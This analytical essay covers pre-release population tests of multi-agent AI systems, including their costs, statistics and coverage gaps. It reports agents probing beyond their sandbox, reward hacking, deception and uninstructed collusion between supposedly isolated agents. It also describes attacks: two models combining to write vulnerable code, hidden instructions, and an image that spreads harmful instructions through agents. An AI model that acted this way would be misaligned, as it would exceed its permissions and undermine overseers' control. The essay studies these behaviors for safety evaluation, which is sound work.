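In their paper on Emergence World, Akkil and colleagues ask for certification "in representative population mixtures". A candidate model would run alongside other companies' models, in the configurations that customers use. Their platform can also stage shocks, such as a phishing attack, a sudden shortage or one agent that turns malicious, and record whether the damage spreads and how the population recovers. Staging shocks would test a safeguard better than waiting for trouble to arise by chance. Akkil and colleagues do not say who would certify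 models, how long the test would last or what result would count as a pass, and their five simulated towns provide only weak evidence that a model behaves differently depending on which other models are present.

The idea also has some international support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists "multi-agent red-teaming" as a priority. In this kind of test, testers attack several agents that work together. A companion report on managing the risks of agents includes "multi-agent stability" among its ten principles. Bengio and colleagues present the main report as a consensus on research priorities, not policy, so it does not oblige developers to run such tests.

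Population runs can also help a developer choose between versions of a model, even without a pass mark for release. Suppose a developer is unsure how readily its model should refuse requests. A cautious version may do better than a more permissive one in a population with many attackers, and worse where nearly everyone is honest. Running both versions with different shares of attackers would show the share above which the cautious version does better.

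### Two hundred agents at work

A representative mixture requires a rule for choosing the models. In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, Jiang and Colditz (2026) sampled roughly according to each developer's estimated share of use. They borrowed their cohort design from epidemiology, where researchers follow a defined group of people, record habits such as smoking, and see who later falls ill. Their cohort was 200 agents built on nine models from five developers. Every agent worked through the same 18 data-analysis tasks and kept a notebook from one task to the next.

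The researchers wanted to know whether curious agents are more likely to overstep their assignment. The instructions named the files each task required but neither encouraged nor forbade opening the others. Opening an unnecessary file in the task folder counted as curiosity. Leaving the folder, inspecting the machine or trying something the software blocked counted as probing. Curiosity occurred in 23 percent of tasks and probing in 18 percent.

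The odds of probing were 1.96 times as high when an agent had already been curious in the same task, with a 95 percent interval from 1.08 to 3.55. This comparison adjusts for the model, the task and the agent's progress. If curiosity causes probing, preventing curiosity would prevent about a quarter of the probing. But something else may cause both. For example, an agent that misunderstood a task might open extra files and then search outside the folder.

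Following many agents for many tasks revealed patterns that a short test would miss. Only 72 agents ever probed, but they did so in about half of their tasks. Agents showed curiosity in 32 percent of the first six tasks and 19 percent of the rest, while the rate of probing hardly changed. In a second cohort, which had 106 agents, when two agents on the same model answered the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19 percent of pairs.

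The design also lets behavior arise without instructions to produce it. When an agent is told to be curious, its curiosity mainly shows that it follows instructions. An audit of 576 agent-society studies raised this objection to prompts that steer agents. Because every agent gets the same tasks, researchers can report how often a behavior occurs instead of collecting striking incidents.

The cohort provides evidence about AI systems, but it is not a simulated society. Jiang and Colditz describe no contact between the agents, so their study cannot test for collusion or the collapse of a shared resource. It is also not a pre-release test, because the researchers enrolled only generally available models and excluded previews. A developer could adapt the study by giving one group of agents separate folders and another group shared workspaces. The difference in probing between the groups would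 show how much the agents affect one another.

### What developers do before a release

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI method that simulates a model's deployment, though not a population. The method takes real ChatGPT conversations without identifying details, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the candidate model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Because real users wrote the messages, the candidate classifies a conversation as a test about as rarely as a deployed model does.

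When the real rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of 1.5 or more between models, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92 percent of the time in the categories where a comparison was possible. A set of deliberately difficult prompts was right 54 percent of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

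The method tests one reply at a time, and no other copy of the model reads that reply. It can estimate how often a model deceives a user, but not what happens when one copy deceives another and the second acts on the deception. Williams and colleagues report that in early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their estimates. Those experiments involved conversations with users, so they provide little evidence about groups of agents.

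According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the developers of the Swiss open model Apertus test every release candidate by hand in five languages. Some test conversations involve a malicious user who pretends to have harmless motives. The full results and a recommendation from the safety and security lead then inform the decision on whether to release the model. Outside evaluators, including a security company and a federal laboratory, get early access. A project that already makes release decisions this way could also run a population test and stop a release if the result were bad.

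Population tests are probably not yet routine in the industry. In a companion report that drew on information from leading developers, Bengio and colleagues describe practices for multi-agent systems as still an area of research. Akkil and colleagues write that current safety certification evaluates models in isolation. A developer could be running population tests without publishing them.

### A trial with 239 agents

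A trial in California gives an idea of how much computing a population of working agents needs. In June 2026, residents of Edge Esmeralda, a month-long temporary village, could each have a personal agent that recommended events, answered questions and negotiated introductions with other residents' agents. According to Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, 239 agents processed 17.5 billion tokens in four weeks, or about 2.6 million tokens per agent per day.

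The figure probably understates token use on the days an agent was active, because many residents stayed for only part of the month. Edge Esmeralda (2026) announced that it expected more than 500 people in total and about 150 at a time, which implies an average stay of about eight days. If agents worked only while their owners were there, the average would be closer to 9 million tokens per active day.

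Residents sent 4,866 recorded messages, so the agents processed about 3.6 million tokens per message. The agents probably used most of these tokens for work that residents never saw, such as rereading instructions and memories or negotiating with other agents. Agents in a simulated society would have similar overheads.

Agents in the trial, each working for its own owner, also used up the credits they all shared, which is the kind of failure that population tests are meant to find. Cosmos Institute concludes that agents can each serve their owners well and still cause problems for the community. However, the trial is weak evidence about any particular model, because the organizers may have provided too few credits.

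Its records also suggest how human approval would slow a semi-open sandbox. When two agents agreed on an introduction, their negotiation typically took 4.9 seconds, but the typical time from discovering a match to both people accepting it was 20 hours. If every step in a sandbox took 20 hours to approve, a chain of actions could have only 18 steps in 15 days. A safety reviewer on duty would presumably answer faster than a resident deciding whether to meet a stranger.

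### The cost of 59 runs

The number of tokens needed for 59 runs, enough to put a 5 percent bound on the risk of a bad outcome if all of them are clean, is

tokens = agents × days × runs × tokens per agent per day

At the average use from the California trial, 1,000 agents running for 15 days would use about 2.3 trillion tokens. The table shows the cost of several designs at $2 per million tokens, the price OpenAI charged in 2023 for the model behind Smallville. Each additional dollar per million tokens would add $2.3 million to the cost of the design with 1,000 agents and average use.

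| Agents per run | Tokens per agent per day | Total tokens for 59 runs of 15 days | Cost at $2 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 million | 23 billion | $46,000 |
| 100 | 2.6 million | 230 billion | $460,000 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 million | 2.3 trillion | $4.6 million |
| 1,000 | 9 million | 8 trillion | $16 million |

Prompt caching can reduce the bill. Much of an agent's prompt, such as its rules and tool descriptions, stays the same from turn to turn. The provider stores its processing of that repeated text and charges less when the text appears again. The model still writes a new reply each time, unlike with the caching in Light Society.

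Suppose a provider charges $2 per million input tokens, $10 per million output tokens and a tenth of the input price for cached text. If 95 percent of tokens are input and 80 percent of that input is cached, the price of the 1,000-agent test falls from about $5.6 million to $2.4 million. The overall saving is well below the 90 percent discount on cached text because new input and all output still cost the full price. It would be smaller if the scaffold put the current time at the top of every prompt, since this kind of caching usually covers only the text before the first change.

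List prices matter less to a developer that runs the candidate on its own machines, but it would still have to pay for rivals' models in a mixed population. Time is another constraint. If the towns run in real time, as in Emergence World, 59 consecutive 15-day runs would take almost two and a half years. Running them all at once would take 15 days but require processing about 1.8 million tokens per second.

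Besides tokens, a developer has to budget for reviewing what the agents did. At Emergence World's average of about 1,400 actions per agent, the 1,000-agent test would produce some 83 million actions. The classifier in that study flagged deception 81 times across the five towns. At the same rate per action, the larger test would produce more than 90,000 flags. Automated checks against logs could settle some of them.

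A test with ten agents per run costs a hundredth as much and gives the same statistical bound, although only for groups of ten.

### Objections and replies

Critics can object that a test that finds no problems would create false confidence. A developer might cite 59 peaceful towns as proof of safety even though its customers use different scaffolds and face real attackers. A simulation can be far off even when it starts from real conversations. In OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4, the predicted rate of one misbehavior, calculator hacking, was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the rate in real use was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved, rather than from changes in what users asked. A simulated society has to imitate other agents as well as tools, so its errors could easily be larger.

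One reply is that, as with simulated users, a failure can justify delaying a release even though a pass proves little. Developers can also check their forecasts after release. Williams and colleagues finalized their predictions for GPT-5.4 before examining the real rates, and so discovered the 21-fold error. A developer could do the same for a population, for example by predicting how often customers' agents will exhaust a shared service. After several releases, it could use its record of forecasts to judge how far to trust the simulations.

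The lack of an agreed pass mark is harder to fix. Nobody has established how many thefts in a simulated town are too many, and the answer should depend on the harm. A developer might tolerate an occasional wasted purchase but not a leaked password. It could avoid setting an absolute limit by requiring the candidate to do no worse than the model it replaces. The approximate number of runs for each model is then

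n = (1.645 + 0.84)² · 2p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the share of runs in which each model fails, assumed to be the same for both, and d is the largest increase that the developer would accept. If p and d are both 10 percent, each model needs 112 runs for an 80 percent chance of showing that the candidate is less than 10 percentage points worse, with a 5 percent risk of wrongly passing one that is exactly 10 points worse. The two models together need 224 runs, almost four times as many as the 59-run test. Each new model could be slightly worse than the last and still pass, so the developer should keep one old model as a permanent reference.

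Publishing the pass mark also lets developers tune their models to the test. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to stay just below any fixed threshold they know about, and recommend monitoring a market with hidden measures that change over time. Before a pre-release test, the developer could give its criteria to an outside evaluator and keep them out of the agents' prompts and training data. Readers could then check that nobody changed the criteria after seeing the results.

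Mixed populations include models the developer does not control. A developer can buy access to rivals' released models but usually not to their next ones, and providers retire old versions. Akkil and colleagues say they will document the closest successor when one of their models becomes unavailable. This helps readers but does not reproduce the original town. Terms of use can also restrict what a tester may publish, and Jiang and Colditz chose only models whose terms allow publication of evaluations.

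Developers could repeat the test whenever an important rival model appears, much as Tomašev and colleagues want agents to renew their certificates. They could also replace one rival model with another in the test. If the result stays the same, there is less reason to worry about the next replacement. An independent laboratory could test several companies' unreleased models together, but it would need secure facilities to protect trade secrets. Bengio and colleagues list secure infrastructure for outside evaluators among their research priorities.

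Even with every model available, a mixture based on market share can miss dangerous combinations. Suppose trouble starts only when two agents running a particular model meet, and that model has a 5 percent share of use. Only about 9 percent of randomly drawn ten-agent towns, or roughly five of 59, would contain at least two such agents. Market share also doesn't show which agents meet, since two popular models may serve customers who never deal with each other. A developer should therefore run a representative mixture to estimate how often problems occur, and add towns with unusual combinations to look for problems that would rarely appear in the representative towns.

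Careful testing also puts a developer at a disadvantage if its rivals skip it. Tomašev and colleagues warn that safer agents could lose out in a market because their checks make them slower and more expensive, and suggest certificates that customers would pay extra for. Certificates could work for population tests only if customers have reason to believe that a certified model behaves better in use, and none of these proposals has yet produced evidence of that.

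## Which situations the simulations sample and which they miss

A certificate based on simulated populations is informative only about interaction regimes (kinds of situation) like the simulated ones. The table compares the regimes in eight cases, using the largest runs for OASIS and Light Society.

| Case | Agents | Models | Duration | Membership | People taking part | Stakes | Adversaries | Tools or actions | Runs |
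|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallville | 25 | 1 | 2 simulated days | Closed | No | Pretend | No | Moving, talking, using objects | 1 |
| OASIS | 1 million | 1 | 3 simulated hours | Closed | No | Pretend | One source of false news | Up to 21 social media actions | 1 |
| Light Society | 1 billion | 1 surrogate | 100 rounds | Closed | No | Pretend | No | Holding one of three opinions | 5 |
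| Emergence World | 10 per town | 1 or 4 | 15 days | Changes only by vote or death | No | Pretend | Some roles that encourage conflict | More than 120 tools | Several, 1 published per town |
| Magentic Marketplace | 400 | 9, scored separately | One round of shopping | Closed | No | Pretend | Dishonest sellers | 5 actions | 5 per setting |
| GovSim | 5 | 1 | Up to 12 simulated months | Closed | No | Pretend | One selfish newcomer in one test | Fishing and talking | 5 per setting |
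| Simulated Voat forum | About 610 | 1 | 30 simulated days | Open, at preset rates | No | Pretend | Hostile personas | Forum actions | 30 |
| Moltbook | 183,565 active by July 31 | Unknown | 6 months studied | Open | Yes | Real | Yes | Vary by owner | 1 |

All seven sandboxes used pretend stakes and had no human participants. Only Emergence World compared a mixed population with homogeneous ones, and only Magentic Marketplace systematically tested several kinds of attack. The agents with the most tools lived in towns of ten, while the billion agents in Light Society could only change an opinion. Anthropic's Project Deal and the village trial in California involved real people and real stakes, but neither lasted longer than about a month.

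Two features may each appear in some simulation but never in the same one. Even if each of the eight features between "Agents" and "Tools or actions" had only two settings, there would be 256 combinations, and these cases cover only a few of them. For example, no sandbox in the table combined several companies' models with dishonest sellers and a large population.

### Coverage as a sampling problem

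A poll of city residents is weak evidence about farmers, however many people it reaches. Similarly, runs of a simulation support claims about regimes like the ones they include. The expected harm after release is a sum over all regimes r:

expected harm = Σᵣ wᵣ · fᵣ · cᵣ

Here w is the regime's share of deployment, f is the chance that a group of agents fails in it, and c is the harm a failure causes. Runs without failures give an upper bound on f only for the regimes the tester included.

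Suppose customers operate 10,000 groups of agents, and 1 percent of those groups face a coordinated attack. The figures below are invented and illustrate a possible result.

| Regime | Groups | Chance of failure | Expected failures | Cost of each failure | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 9,900 | 0.1% | About 10 | $1,000 | About $10,000 |
| Coordinated attack | 100 | 50% | 50 | $100,000 | $5 million |

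If none of the developer's 59 runs includes an attack, there is a 94 percent chance that all of them are clean. The developer would then correctly put the failure rate below 5 percent, since the true rate across all groups is about 0.6 percent. But the attacks account for 99.8 percent of the harm. Leaving out a regime with a 1 percent share can hide at most one percentage point of failures, but the regime's small share doesn't limit how much harm is missed.

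Drawing the 59 runs at random from real deployment would help only a little, because there is a 55 percent chance that none would include an attack. Including the attack on purpose is much more efficient. Five runs with an attack have a 97 percent chance of producing at least one failure, while it would take about 690 randomly drawn runs to have the same chance of revealing a failure under attack. The developer can then weight the results by each regime's estimated share of use.

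*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, recommends that test environments include rare situations, especially high-stakes ones. It describes one such situation, the US stock market crash of May 6, 2010. Shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, while trading volume was almost eight times as high as at the same time the day before. Later studies concluded that trading algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. A year has about 6,500 trading periods of 15 minutes, so a test on a few hundred chosen at random would probably have missed the crash.

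Testers can deliberately include rare conditions only if they have thought of them. In July 2026, supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation communicated and acted together, although nobody had designed the test to study that behavior.

### A checklist of risk factors

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists seven factors that can make groups of agents fail. Testers can use the list to find situations they have overlooked. The table marks which factors the simulations have tested.

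| Risk factor | Meaning | Exercised? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Private information leads to deception, conflict or poor coordination | Yes | Sellers with fake awards in Magentic Marketplace |
| Network effects | A small change in the agents or their connections changes the whole group | Partly | Six kinds of network in Light Society |
| Selection pressures | Competition and repeated replacement favor harmful traits | Partly | Strategies that spread by imitation in the games of Willis and colleagues |
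| Destabilizing dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops | Partly | Retaliation in Emergence World's Grok town |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or they use binding commitments as threats | Partly | Trust games in SILICA and Light Society |
| Emergent agency | A group gains abilities or goals that none of its members has | No clear case | None |
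| Multi-agent security | Attackers use many agents, or an attack spreads between agents | Partly | Hidden instructions in Magentic Marketplace |

The simulations can miss large parts of a factor marked "partly". The trust games test whether agents rely on each other, but none of the eight cases was designed to test a binding threat, such as one to delete shared files automatically unless the other agents pay. The feedback loops in the towns and fishing games also developed over hours or simulated months, whereas those in financial markets can develop in minutes.

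Smaller experiments fill some of the gaps. One experiment in the checklist paper studied how errors spread by having GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles. The share of factual questions that the model could answer from the text fell from about 96 percent to under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite. The paper also describes a study by Vallinder and Hughes in which successful strategies passed to later generations of agents. Claude populations kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time, while cooperation among GPT-4 agents started at around 70 percent and declined.

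The security studies show why testing one model at a time can miss a danger. According to the same report, Jones and colleagues tried to produce vulnerable code using a capable, cautious model and a weaker one without safeguards. Each model alone succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, but together they succeeded 43 percent of the time. The figures are out of date because all these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, but a tester could repeat the experiments with a candidate model.

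The gap for emergent agency is harder to fill. In 2025, the researchers knew of no example among advanced AI agents that posed an obvious risk, and they note that realistic experiments with many copies are very expensive. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced the checklist, states that most of the dynamics on it had not yet emerged, so the checklist is partly a forecast. Its compilers also warn that it may be incomplete.

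### Many copies, few independent agents

Adding more copies of a model does little to widen coverage, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. Researchers measure this with the effective number of independent agents, which is the number of agents divided by the design effect, the correction for agents that resemble one another. If every pair among N agents has the same correlation ρ, the effective number is

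N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1) · ρ)

As N grows, N_eff approaches 1/ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 limits any population to the equivalent of two independent agents.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.696 between agents running on the same model in markets where agents bet on uncertain outcomes. Increasing the number of agents from 5 to 40 left the effective number of independent agents between 1.41 and 1.48, and the market was no more accurate than a single agent. Mixing two model families, Llama and Qwen, raised the effective number to about 2.3. The paper attributes most of the similarity to preference optimization, which trains models to give the kinds of answers people prefer. The models tested were small and open, so larger ones may behave differently.

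Mixing more models helps only to a point. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models classified how pairs of sentences relate to each other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The paper concludes that no panel of current models can exceed about 2.6. This conclusion is too strong, because a panel of less similar models would have a higher limit.

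Agents that read the same evidence also share any errors in it. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) shows that the average answer of any number of agents still has an error variance of at least

σ² + γν²

Here σ² is the variance of the error in the shared evidence, ν² is the variance of the error each agent adds when reading it, and γ is the correlation between the agents' reading errors. If σ² and ν² are both 1 and γ is 0.5, the error variance is 2 with one agent and cannot fall below 1.5 however many agents are added.

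These limits assume that the correlation stays the same as the population grows. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) models it as ρ = cN^(−β) instead. With invented values of c = 1 and β = 0.5, 100 agents are equivalent to about 9 independent ones and 10,000 to about 99. A tester therefore has to measure the correlation at more than one population size.

The network can reduce the effective number even when each agent starts with independent information. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, analyze agents that can pay attention to only part of what they see. If nearly all of that attention goes to one dominant pair of agents, the effective number is at most 8, however large the population. When agents instead pay equal attention to everyone connected to them, and every connection runs both ways, the long-run effective number is

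N_eff = (Σᵢ dᵢ)² / Σᵢ dᵢ²

where d is an agent's number of connections. In a ring of 100 agents with two neighbors each, the result is 100. In a star, where one agent is connected to 99 others that have no other connections, it is about 4.

Extra copies are still useful when the effective number is low, because they help find behavior that occurs by chance once in many turns. If customers will run thousands of copies, the test should too, because many copies making the same mistake at once may do more harm than the same number of separate failures. Testing how the candidate reacts to agents that make different mistakes requires other models. The studies of copies and judges measured answers to questions, so their figures may not apply to conduct such as theft or collusion.

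### The argument that agents alone are insufficient

In March 2026, Li and Tao argued that agents alone, however human-like, are not yet sufficient for social simulation, because the environment and its institutions shape the outcome. The same population can behave very differently under another voting rule, moderation policy or recommendation system. A simulation consisting only of conversations cannot represent a policy that works by changing such rules. To test what happens when a platform shows false posts to fewer users, for example, the simulation needs a rule for who sees which post.

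The starting conditions also affect what a simulation can test. Li and Tao distinguish between information that exists and information that agents know about. If every agent's prompt contains a new regulation, the researcher has already decided how far the news spreads. In Smallville, by contrast, only Isabella knew about the party at the start, so researchers could observe how the invitation spread.

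Li and Tao write about simulations of people, but their argument also applies to tests of AI systems. In an experiment that supports it, Liu and colleagues gave each of 24 agents, all running on the same Qwen model, a different clue to a problem, and put a confident agent with the wrong answer in the most influential position. When agents saw only the most prominent sources, the group was right about 10 percent of the time. Software that gradually reduced the prominence of sources that were getting too much attention raised this to 61 percent, without any change to the model.

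Li and Tao argue that better agents would not make the environment less important, because even a perfect imitation of a person does not determine what information that person receives or which rules apply. They also defend writing down all the rules against the objection that this would bring back the rigidity of older simulations such as Schelling's. They say that leaving the rules out only moves the assumptions into prompts and turn order, where they are harder to check.

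Their argument is a convincing criticism of simulations that change only the agents, but it does not show that population tests cannot work. A developer testing AI systems has an advantage over a social scientist, because much of an agent's environment is software that the developer can copy exactly.

### Three ways to widen coverage

A developer can randomize the environment instead of running the same town 60 times. Suppose it lists eight features with two settings each, such as public or private records and fixed or random turn order, and sets each one by coin toss in every run. Any given combination of three settings would appear in seven or eight of the 60 runs on average, with only a 0.03 percent chance of never appearing. A given combination of all eight would have a 79 percent chance of never appearing. Randomization therefore works well for finding failures that depend on two or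 three of the listed features, but not for finding those that depend on an exact combination of many features or on one that nobody listed.

Li and Tao recommend changing one component at a time and reporting the whole range of results, which makes it easier to find the cause of a failure. A developer could search for failures in random environments and then change one feature at a time to explain them.

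Simulations can use staged shocks to include events that would rarely happen by chance. Akkil and colleagues' platform can stage them, but their comparison of the five towns varied only the model, so it does not show what difference a shock makes. A developer could measure that by running each town with and without the shock, using the same random seeds.

The test also has to last long enough for the damage to spread. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a study by Gu and colleagues in which one malicious image could spread harmful instructions through up to a million agents. If the number of affected agents started at one and doubled every round, it would reach only 32 after five rounds but about a million after 20. Akkil and colleagues call staged events "genuine black swan events" from the agents' point of view, but testers can stage only the events they think of.

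Replayed deployment data can include situations that nobody thought of. OpenAI already replays real conversations to test single replies. To test a population of agents, a developer could replay recorded prices, service failures and messages from other companies' agents. If 1 percent of episodes come from a particular set of conditions, a log of 100,000 would contain about 1,000 of them, and the developer could test those more often than they occur. Emergence World could also use recorded news instead of live news, so that every town received the same events.

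A log stops being realistic once the candidate model does something the original agent didn't. If the candidate offers a seller $80 where the original agent offered $100, the recorded reply no longer fits. Simulated agents can take over at that point, but the rest of the run then depends on how well they imitate real ones. Logs are also limited to what earlier models could do. If the candidate is the first model that can run a business for a month without help, no log will show how other agents respond to such a business.
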